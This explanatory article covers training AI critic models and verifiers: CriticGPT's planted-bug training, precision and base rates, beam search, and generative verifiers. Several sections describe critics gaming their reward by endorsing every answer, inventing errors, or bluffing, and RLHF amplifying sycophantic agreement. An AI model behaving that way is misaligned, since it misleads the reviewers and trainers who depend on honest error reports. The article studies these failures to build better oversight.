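# Training critic models to find errors rather than endorse answers

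## What a critic model is, and why approving can pay better than checking

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes what is wrong with the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, the generator. Critics are in demand because there are too few human reviewers. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that models can now produce candidate solutions to research problems faster than experts can review them.

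Two kinds of model related to critics, verifiers and reward models, appear throughout the literature. A verifier judges whether an answer is correct, with or without giving reasons. A generative verifier gives its verdict as generated text, often after written reasoning. A reward model scores an output with a single number, which developers use as the reward when training another model. A critique that ends in a verdict also does a verifier's job, but judging an answer and critiquing it are different skills. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates discrimination (telling good solutions from bad) from critiquing (giving feedback that a generator can act on). It objects that a reward model reduces a complicated evaluation to a number, which gives the generator no information about what to change.

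A small program makes the difference concrete. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, print a Python function that should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression with first term a and common difference d. The right formula is a + (n − 1) × d. The function computes a + (n − 2) × d. Imagine three critiques of it:

- The function should subtract 1 from n, not 2. For a = 1, n = 5, d = 2 it returns 7, but the fifth term of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 is 9.
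- The function applies the standard formula and is correct.
- The function is wrong, because Python will add a before it multiplies by d. The product needs brackets.

Only the critique about subtracting 1 is useful. The approving critique is an endorsement, meaning a verdict that the answer is correct, whether or not it is. The critique about brackets is a false alarm, because Python multiplies first. A false alarm is a reported error that does not exist, which papers also call a hallucinated bug or a spurious issue. The brackets critique still reaches the right verdict, because the function is wrong, so a grader who looks only at the verdict will score it as highly as the critique that found the real flaw.

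### How reinforcement learning trains a critic

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, receives a prompt (here a question with an answer) and samples several outputs (here critiques). Some procedure gives each output a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward ones less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The update strengthens any habit that raised the reward, including unwanted ones.

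A raw reward means little without a baseline, because 0.6 is a good result where 0.2 is typical and a bad one where 0.9 is. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward. Confusingly, the older literature calls that network a critic as well; it writes no critiques and has nothing to do with the critics discussed here. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function and compares each output with the others sampled for the same prompt. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, output i gets the advantage

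A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model samples eight critiques of the flawed function, and two get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the example provides no training signal. This is a particular problem for critics, because a model that has drifted into approving everything produces eight approvals of a wrong answer, all with a reward of 0. The habit can therefore remove the signal that would have corrected it.

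### Recall, precision and how common errors are

Recall is the share of real errors that a critic reports. Precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. Precision depends heavily on how often the answers are wrong, not only on the critic itself.

If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a critic that approves every answer is right 80% of the time but finds no errors. A critic that catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones is right 88% of the time. If a better generator gets only 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, the critic that always approves is right 98% of the time, while the one that checks is right about 90% of the time, assuming it catches and wrongly flags answers at the same rates.

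| | 200 of 1,000 wrong | 20 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors reported by the checking critic | 160 | 16 |
| False alarms from the checking critic | 80 | 98 |
| Its precision | 67% | 14% |
| Its accuracy | 88% | 90% |
| Accuracy of always approving | 80% | 98% |

The checking critic is the same in both columns, but its precision drops sharply when there are 980 correct answers it can wrongly flag. In general, if a share w of answers is wrong, and the critic flags a share R of the wrong answers (its recall) and a share F of the correct ones, its precision is wR / (wR + (1 − w)F).

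In the last two rows, approving every answer scores higher than checking. If training gives one point for each correct verdict, a critic's average reward equals its accuracy. With 20 wrong answers, a critic that approves everything without reading averages 0.98, while one that checks averages 0.90. Compared with approving everything, a critic gains a point for each real error it flags and loses one for each false alarm. Checking therefore scores higher only if more than half of the critic's flags are real errors, and a critic early in training may well fall short of that.

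Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, trained a model to judge single steps of mathematical reasoning and rewarded it for matching each step's label. In one of their datasets, 70.2% of the steps were labelled "correct". They observed in early experiments that such imbalance could make the model degenerate, since saying "correct" most of the time already scored well, so they discarded examples from the larger class until the two were equal. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, had mostly wrong solutions in their training data, and their verifier drifted towards calling everything false until they balanced the set. Balancing removes the incentive to favour one label during training, but it doesn't change the error rate the critic meets afterwards. When real errors are rare, a critic trained on balanced data can still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

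Models tend to approve even without being trained as judges. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) prompted fourteen models, of the Gemini 2.5 generation and earlier, to judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid. Overall accuracy still looked fine because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly those two rates would be right 91% of the time, and one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

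Better evaluations therefore report results on flawed and correct answers separately. *ProcessBench* asks a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or declare that there is none. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), it reports accuracy on flawed solutions, accuracy on correct ones, and their harmonic mean as the headline figure. A model that always approves gets 100% on the correct solutions and 0% on the flawed ones, so its headline figure is zero. Without that separation, a judge's errors distort everything it measures. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge that accepts 30% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones overrates any generator whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates any above it.

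On hard research problems the proportions flip, and nearly every candidate is wrong. Rejecting everything then gives high accuracy and loses every discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore fix the share of valid solutions that a verifier may lose, and within that limit maximise the share of invalid ones that it rejects. They also put a price on the result. If a share p of candidates is valid, the number that experts must read for each valid solution kept is

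1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)),

where TNR is the share of invalid candidates rejected and FNR the share of valid ones lost. With 5% of candidates valid and 5% of those lost, a verifier that rejects half of the invalid candidates leaves experts eleven to read for each valid one. One that rejects 90% leaves three.

### Showing an error and showing correctness

The critique about subtracting 1 identifies a specific place in the program, so anyone can check it by running the function on the three numbers and comparing 7 with 9, whatever the rest of the program does. An approval is harder to check because it doesn't identify any such place. A program that passes a hundred tests may fail the next, and only a formal proof or a test of every possible input would establish that it is correct.

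In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a witness of incorrectness as an object that certifies an error and that a reader can verify from a local excerpt of the answer. It could be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test, a slip in one line of algebra, or a contradiction between two passages. A reader may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid throughout, yet easily confirm that one step does not follow from the step before. They define a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is stricter than most usage. When no critic produces a witness, they conclude only that the answer has survived scrutiny. They also concede that errors can't be verified this way in some fields, including subjective evaluation. A critic can point at a weak paragraph in an essay, but two readers may never agree that it is weak.

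Nie and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was much better at checking a proposed error than at judging a whole solution in research-level mathematics. They measured this with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that the model's scores put a randomly chosen good item and a randomly chosen bad one in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single proposed errors, though the easier task can begin only after something has proposed the error. The checker must also judge how serious an error is. Their system sorts proposed errors into hallucinated, minor and substantial, and deciding whether a real error invalidates a proof may require reading well beyond the line that contains it.

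An approval is only as informative as the search for errors behind it. In the example with 200 wrong answers, both critics write "no errors found" when they approve an answer, but 40 of the 760 answers approved by the checking critic are wrong (about 5%), compared with 200 of the 1,000 approved by the always-approving critic (20%). *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) relies on a stronger version of this idea, that a proof is more likely to be valid when extensive searching has found no issue. But when Nie and colleagues had one model vote repeatedly on whole solutions, the share of invalid solutions it rejected rose and then levelled off, presumably because the later votes missed the same errors as the earlier ones.

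During training, a checker can therefore often confirm an error report directly, while a reward for approval has to rely on a label from another source or on trust. A later section covers Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis of when rewarding unchecked approvals teaches a model to bluff.

### What a reward can pay for

Training can reward a critic for giving the right verdict, for locating the error correctly, or for writing a critique that has a useful consequence. The three critiques of the flawed function score differently under each of these rewards.

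| Critique | Pay for the verdict | Pay for the location | Pay for a successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1, not 2 | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| The function is correct | No | No | Very unlikely |
| Brackets are missing | Yes | No | Only by luck |

Rewarding the critic for its verdict requires the least labeling, since each answer needs only one label. Shao and colleagues began this way with mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs. They then pointed out that a verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while inventing the issues it listed, as the missing brackets illustrate.

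To reward a critic for locating an error, someone must know where the error is. People can mark errors by hand, or they can insert errors themselves, as the trainers of OpenAI's CriticGPT did. However, a critic that finds a real error no annotator noticed may get no reward for it, or even be penalized.

Some training methods reward a critic for what its critique leads to instead of grading the critique itself. Xie and colleagues give the critique to a generator, which revises its program, and reward the critic if the revision passes the tests. A counterexample that makes the program fail is also a consequence, and a more direct one. A successful repair is weaker evidence of a good critique than it seems, because a generator told to look for missing brackets may reread the line and notice the n − 2 on its own. And if the program was already correct, the critic is rewarded for any critique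 that doesn't lead the generator to break it.

When there are no labels, marked errors or tests, developers have commonly relied on human preference instead. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns a score r for each output such that the probability of preferring y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. If raters like agreement, the scores will reflect that preference, and optimisation will amplify it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, under light optimisation, agreement with false beliefs rises if the reward gives agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones.

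They also measured how often that happens. For factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but endorsements scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement with the user's mistake more frequent, while on the others it made agreement less frequent. The experiment tested responses to a user's own stated belief, so applying the result to critics is an extrapolation, though a small one when the answer under review is the user's own work or one the user plainly hopes is right.

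## CriticGPT: learning from bugs that people planted

Human preferences are safer to train on when the raters already know what the critic should have found. OpenAI used this principle in 2024 to train a critic called CriticGPT. It paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then had the same programmers judge which critiques found them. CriticGPT built on an earlier OpenAI project in which critics learned purely by imitation.

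### Critiques learned by imitation

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked with summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. A labeller read a passage, such as a short story or a news article, and asked for a summary of one aspect of it. A model wrote the summary, and labellers listed its flaws. In one example, the model's summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, although the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve". The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the story is set in a video game.

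The researchers fine-tuned language models on more than 15,000 critiques of such summaries. They used supervised learning, without a reward, so the models learned to reproduce what people had written. The same models also learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had any flaw and whether a given critique was valid and helpful, and the probability of "yes" served as a score. A model asked for a critique always wrote one, even of a perfect summary, so the score was needed to decide whether to ask.

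To test whether the critiques were useful, the team asked labellers to look for flaws in summaries, some with the help of eight model-written critiques and some without. Labellers found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. When they reviewed the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with it. Unaided labellers had therefore passed many summaries in which they would have recognised a flaw if someone had pointed it out.

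A longer list of flaws could also mean that labellers were accepting bad suggestions. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and counted how often other labellers found the planted flaw. Unaided labellers found it 27% of the time and aided labellers 45%, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the aided critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unaided ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

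The researchers also tested whether a model that can tell an answer is poor can point out the flaw to a person. They had a model write two answers to the same question and tried different ways of choosing the better one. The discriminator method uses the model's yes/no score. In the critique method, the model criticises both answers, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the milder flaw wins. The discriminator method chose better on summaries, and its lead stayed roughly constant from the smallest model to the largest. It also did better on a task of satisfying logical formulas, while the critique method did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

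Saunders and colleagues took the result on summaries as a sign that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. The comparison was somewhat generous to critiques, since a person filtered out the bad ones and the model could try objections in which it had little confidence. But they also suggest another explanation, that a discriminator might recognise the writing style of labellers whose answers tend to be poor, without noticing any flaw.

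*MMPCBench* (2026) found a loose parallel in much newer models. It tests whether models object to flawed inputs, rather than flawed answers. Across five reasoning models, the final reply omitted 46% of the input flaws that the model had mentioned in its reasoning.

A model trained to imitate human critiques is unlikely to write one that no labeller would have written, which limits its ability to catch what labellers miss. Reinforcement learning could go further, but it needs a reward, and labellers agreed on which of two critiques was better only about 75% of the time.

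### Planting a bug and rating the critiques

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. They took questions and answers from the data stream that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and kept the answers in which at least half of the lines were Python. Training then went as follows:

1. A contractor edits an answer to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.
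2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three samples.
3. The same contractor sees four critiques of the code side by side, three of them written by models and one made from the contractor's own description, and rates each.
4. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' rankings of overall quality.
5. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

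The team did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but it reported that the bugs became noticeably harder for both critics and researchers to spot. The team replaced the critic in step 2 twice during the months of data collection, so many of the bugs targeted weaknesses of ChatGPT and many others targeted those of an early CriticGPT.

Contractors used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate whether a critique had found the planted bug, whether it had missed any other clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall relative to the others. The reward model learned from the overall ratings. Finding the planted bug therefore raised the critic's reward only indirectly, because a contractor who knew about the bug was likely to rank that critique higher.

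Contractors tended to rate the critique made from their own description higher than independent raters did, though they sometimes preferred a model's critique. In the evaluations, nobody rated their own work.

This arrangement makes it hard for a critic to score well by approving everything. Most of the training programs contained a bug that the rater had planted, so a critique that found nothing wrong had clearly missed it. The arrangement gives weaker protection against invented faults. Raters knew about the bug they had planted but had to check every other claim, and a false claim lowered the critic's score only if they noticed it. The critic also saw few programs for which reporting no bugs would have been correct. The training data included some unmodified code, but even that could contain bugs.

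### Why a known bug makes the ratings steadier

Suppose a contractor has to rank two critiques of an unfamiliar program. One claims that a library call will fail on an empty list, and the other criticizes how the program handles exceptions. To rank them properly, the contractor must find out whether each claim is true, how much it matters, and whether both critiques missed something worse. People needed a critic to do this work. Many ordinary answers contain no severe bug, and the contractor may then rank the critiques by style. A contractor who already knows that line 12 divides by the wrong variable can check in a few seconds whether a critique mentions it.

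McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall on ordinary low-rated code from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed significantly more when the code had a planted bug and came with a description of it.

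The more raters disagree about which critique is better, the smaller the score difference a reward model learns. Under the logistic model described earlier, if 90% of raters prefer one critique to another, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If only 60% prefer it, they differ by about 0.4. The policy then receives little extra reward for writing the better critique, and an irrelevant feature that raters happen to like can easily outweigh that difference.

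The team also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rated their critiques, using a version of the contractors' form, and no human evaluation followed. The researchers suspected that inconsistent ratings had produced a worse reward model. That is plausible, but leaving out the planted bugs also gives the critic fewer severe errors to practise on, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

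If code with planted bugs looks different from ordinary model output, a critic could learn to spot the editing instead of the error. To check for such differences, the team trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models struggled and larger ones improved smoothly, which suggests that the tampering left no easily detected trace.

The gap found on summaries in 2022 had suggested that the discriminator could detect flaws that the critiques didn't mention. Here, critics caught many bugs that the classifier missed, including about 54% of those in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier was not a good enough way to extract a model's knowledge, and they did not pursue the question further.

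### Searching for a longer critique

A critique by CriticGPT consists of quoted pieces of code, called highlights, each followed by a comment. One published example concerns a function that should open files only inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT highlighted that line and commented that directories with similar names would also pass the check, as a path beginning with "/safedir_private" does. It also highlighted the line that opens the file and criticized it for allowing only reading, since users might want to write. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that the critic had caught a real security hole but had overstated the severity of the other issues.

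Each additional comment gives a critic another chance to catch a real bug or report a false one. Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the known bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Reinforcement learning alone produced a conservative critic, with high precision but reduced recall. On natural bugs, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique.

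The team's remedy was a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs after training and leaves the model's weights alone:

1. Append the marker that opens a highlight, so that the model must quote a piece of the answer and comment on it. Sample n = 4 continuations.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best k = 2.
3. Remove the ending of each survivor, along with a last paragraph that contains no highlight. Append the marker again and sample four continuations from each.
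4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until there have been d = 4 rounds.
5. Out of all the critiques from all the rounds, choose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

The first round produces 4 critiques. Each of the three later rounds extends two surviving critiques in four ways, producing 8 more. The total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

The length modifier sets how much reward-model score the search will give up for another highlight. Take three candidate critiques with invented scores:

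| Critique | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.25 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | **1.6** | 2.6 |
| Long | 6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | **3.0** |

The medium critique has two more highlights than the short one, and its reward-model score is 0.4 points lower. That is a drop of 0.2 per added highlight, so the medium critique ranks above the short one once the modifier exceeds 0.2. Going from medium to long lowers the score by a further 0.3 per added highlight, so the long critique ranks first once the modifier exceeds 0.3. If the reward model has learned to give false claims lower scores, adding a comment about a real bug lowers the score little or not at all, so the comment is included even at a low modifier, while a dubious one is included only at a high modifier.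 Raising the modifier therefore increases both recall and false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues used four settings, whose critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights. Their main results for CriticGPT use the four-highlight setting. The modifier is applied only at the last step, so a user can change the balance without retraining the critic. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a generator, because finding out required collecting a separate set of training data for every setting, which was too expensive.

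They also ran the search on ordinary ChatGPT, using the same reward model to choose among its critiques. The critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision, so training the critic had improved it in a way that selection alone could not. Pooling several attempts has also helped in later work on code review. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zeng and colleagues of 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), in which combining several reviews raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by up to 43.67%.

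Because forcing makes each of the 28 candidates start by quoting code to comment on, the search has no natural way to report that a correct program has no errors. Neither of the main tests exposed this problem, because every program in them contained a known bug.

### Results on planted and natural bugs

One test set contained planted bugs held out from training. The other contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had introduced while trying to answer correctly and a human rater had noticed. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. The natural set leans towards easy cases because it contains only errors that people had already caught.

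For comparison, contractors also wrote critiques. They came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look up documentation, and they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. Other contractors then rated the human and model critiques without knowing which was which.

On planted bugs, raters preferred the model critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also thought some people could surely outperform the models.

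CriticGPT's advantage was smaller on natural bugs. Raters preferred it to the human critiques in 62.8% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The researchers gave a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%, which corresponds to roughly 58% to 67% at the usual 95% level. Raters preferred CriticGPT to ordinary ChatGPT at almost the same rate, 62.7%, in part because it produced fewer nitpicks and invented fewer problems.

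The comparison with ChatGPT understates how much training on planted bugs helped, because the production version of ChatGPT had received far more training data and compute than CriticGPT. The team therefore trained another version of ChatGPT on a budget closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than that version on natural bugs, even without the search, which shows that training on planted bugs carried over to errors that nobody had planted.

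The paper estimates that critic training had about the same effect as a 30-fold increase in pre-training compute. The researchers trained critics on models of several sizes and measured how often they missed planted bugs. Larger models missed fewer, with or without critic training. The researchers then extended the trend line for ordinary ChatGPT until it reached the performance of CriticGPT without search. They described this extrapolation as naive. The estimate also applies only to planted bugs, the kind of error the critic was trained on, so the gain on natural bugs may be much smaller.

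Some contractors wrote their reviews with CriticGPT's critique already filled in. They often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones. Their reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors and about as comprehensive as the critic's own. Their rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was higher than for people alone but lower than for the critic alone.

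At a similar level of comprehensiveness, a team of this kind made fewer spurious claims than the critic alone did at any search setting. This fits the way the contractors worked, in which the critic proposed problems and the person removed the bad ones. Overall, however, raters preferred the teams to unaided people 60.4% of the time, which is too close to the critic's 62.8% to show a difference.

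### Answers that had passed as flawless

McAleese and colleagues then tried the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first human rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks involved no code, so they were outside the critic's training. The team sampled one critique for each answer, without the search. When a critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of the "flawless" answers that poorly.

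The fourfold difference has more than one cause. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a general re-rating of answers that had passed as flawless. Part of the difference may come from the critic picking out worse answers, and part from the critique showing reviewers a problem they would otherwise have missed. A critique can also lead a reviewer to see a problem that does not exist. OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of CriticGPT, that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing bugs the critic had invented.

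Of the project's experiments, this one also came closest to testing the critic on mostly sound answers, and 76% of the critic's flags led to no confirmed serious problem. Some of those flags may have identified real but minor faults, so 76% is not a false-alarm rate. Reviewers had to read about four flagged answers for each serious error the critic found. Sorting the answers by the reward model's score for the critique helped, since high-scoring critiques were more likely to catch a problem and less likely to contain an invented one. Nobody reviewed the unflagged answers as carefully, so the critic's recall on this material is unknown.

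The critic was trained on bugs in Python, yet it found hundreds of errors in other kinds of answer. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of programming mistakes.

### Where the critic did not help

In an experiment on competition programming, critiques did not significantly help people judge which of two programs was correct. The researchers could measure this directly because test suites established the right answer. They sampled many solutions to hard problems and paired programs that passed the tests with programs that failed. Contractors saw critiques of both programs and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one, without being able to run the code.

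The researchers suspected an imbalance in effort, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to such problems, while the critic got only one attempt to find the bug. The critic was also an early version, and the experiment did not use the search, so the result doesn't rule out that a stronger critic with more compute would have helped. But this was the paper's only experiment to measure human accuracy against objective correctness, and its result weakens the case that catching more bugs leads to judging answers better.

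Planted bugs also shaped what the critic looked for. For most of the project, the team tracked progress by how often a critic found held-out planted bugs. CriticGPT without search improved more on these than on natural bugs, because it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A contractor asked for a subtle bug will tend to make a small local edit, while a model's own mistake may come from misreading the request or misunderstanding a library. Reviewers who seldom see a kind of error reported may assume the code is free of it. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs instead, hoping to get errors closer to a model's natural ones.

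False alarms were also common. CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT but many more than human reviewers, and the researchers described the absolute rate as "still quite high". They note that in one of their published examples, a review of a short encryption program, at least one of the critic's comments is a hallucinated bug. The false-alarm rates came from programs that did contain an error, which tends to raise a critic's precision.

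The programs were also short, and the critic never had to work across several files. Its format of quoting a passage and commenting on it suits errors that occur in one place. The researchers did not investigate bugs spread over many lines.

They also did not test whether the critiques improved the models later trained on the ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would give better training data, but acknowledged that it might not, because critics can remove some human biases while introducing new ones, and a consistent bias in the ratings could make the trained model worse. In June 2024, OpenAI was nonetheless beginning to integrate critics like CriticGPT into its trainers' work.

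## Generative verifiers: learning to give the right verdict

CriticGPT's training depended on programmers who planted bugs and rated critiques. Solutions to mathematics problems with known answers are cheaper to label, because a program can mark each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference. A verifier can learn from those marks alone.

Before 2024, developers usually trained such verifiers as classifiers, known as discriminative verifiers. A discriminative verifier reads a problem x and a solution y and outputs a number r(x, y) between 0 and 1. Training lowers −log r(x, y) for correct solutions and −log(1 − r(x, y)) for incorrect ones. The model produces no text, so it can't work through a calculation before giving a score.

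### The verdict as the next word

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, dropped the separate score and had the model answer in words. Their method, GenRM, uses next-token prediction, the ordinary training objective of language models, in which the model learns to give a high probability to each successive word or word fragment of a text. They append the question I = "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the solution and train on a one-word reply:

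loss = −log p(Yes | x, y, I) if y is correct, and −log p(No | x, y, I) if it is not.

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 if the solution is correct. If the solution is wrong and "No" gets the remaining 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. After training, the score of a solution is p(Yes | x, y, I).

Because verdicts and solutions are now both text, one model can learn to produce both. The joint loss is

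L = L_verify + λ · L_solve,

where L_solve is the next-token loss on correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1/3 or 1/4, depending on the task. Practice at writing solutions improved verification on every task they tried, although too much of it made verification worse. The benefit also ran the other way, with verification data improving the solutions the model wrote.

The more important version, GenRM-CoT, first writes a rationale v that checks the solution step by step, then answers Yes or No. The loss covers every token of the rationale as well as the verdict. Since a rationale may run to hundreds of tokens and the verdict is a single word, most of this training consists of imitating rationales.

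Two rationales for the same solution can lead to different verdicts. The researchers therefore sample K rationales and average the scores:

score = (1/K) × [p(Yes | x, y, v₁, I) + … + p(Yes | x, y, v_K, I)].

They call this majority voting, though it averages probabilities instead of counting votes, and they normally use K = 32. Here is an invented example with K = 4:

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | Average |
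|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Wrong solution | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

If the verifier had sampled only v₃ for each solution, it would have ranked the wrong one higher. Averaging ranks them correctly because most of the rationales don't contain the error. If all of them contained the same error, averaging would not help.

In one published example, a man cancels a $60 cable package. He takes Netflix for $10 and a bundle of two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off the bundle. The solution misreads "$10 each" as $10 for both services, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A discriminative verifier scored the solution 0.999. GenRM-CoT recalculated the bundle's price, and its averaged score was 0.0015.

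### Where the rationales came from

Two of the tasks were joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically. A program could write perfect rationales for these. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the team had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the rationales.

Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to check solutions and keeping the rationales whose verdicts matched the labels left many poor rationales in the data, because a random guess gives the right verdict half the time. They instead showed Gemini a reference solution, meaning any model-written solution that had reached the correct answer, and told it to use the reference to find the erroneous step in the solution being checked. They discarded rationales with the wrong verdict and dropped any solution for which no more than half of the rationales agreed with the automatic answer check. They did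 not give the verifier the reference, since it would not have one in use.

Rationales written with a reference produced a much better verifier. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, and the researchers suspected this was because it reduced the effect of errors in individual rationales. *ScalePRM* (2025) later used no references and had a Qwen3-32B model judge each step by its own reasoning.

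### The 2024 experiments

The main test was best-of-N selection, in which a fixed generator writes N solutions to a problem and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. For GSM8K, the generator was again Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the verifiers were Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The training set drew on about 7,200 problems and had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions overall, with at most 16 of each per problem.

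Selecting solutions with GenRM-CoT raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On the string tasks, where the verifier was trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six, the average rose from 5% to 45.3%. That was close to the result of an oracle that always picks a correct solution when there is one.

The team also took verifiers trained only on grade-school problems and tested them on harder material. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, selection among 32 solutions raised the result from 28% to 44.6%. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, allows a comparison at several levels:

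| MMLU subject | Generator alone | Discriminative verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement over the generator came from having a trained verifier of either kind. GenRM-CoT scored 0.5 to 3.5 points higher than the discriminative verifier, with larger gains on the harder subjects. The version that answers Yes or No without reasoning did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better, so GenRM-CoT's gain came mainly from the written reasoning rather than from expressing the score as a word. Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was only prompted to judge, did worse with 32 votes than the smaller Gemma verifiers.

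On MATH, GenRM-CoT needed 6.4 times fewer solutions than the discriminative verifier to reach the same result. But it wrote 32 rationales for each solution, which takes far more computation than producing a single score. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared a fine-tuned GenRM with self-consistency, which uses no verifier and takes the most common answer among many solutions. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, GenRM needed 8 times as much computation to match self-consistency, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%.

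Best-of-N selection also reveals little about false alarms because it depends only on which solution scores highest. A verifier that scores every correct solution at 0.4 and every wrong one at 0.1 selects perfectly, but it would reject every solution if a user asked it for yes-or-no verdicts.

### Reinforcement learning in place of imitation

Zhang and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a next step, and by 2025 several groups had used it to train verifiers. The verifier writes its own reasoning and is rewarded only for its verdict, so nobody has to supply rationales.

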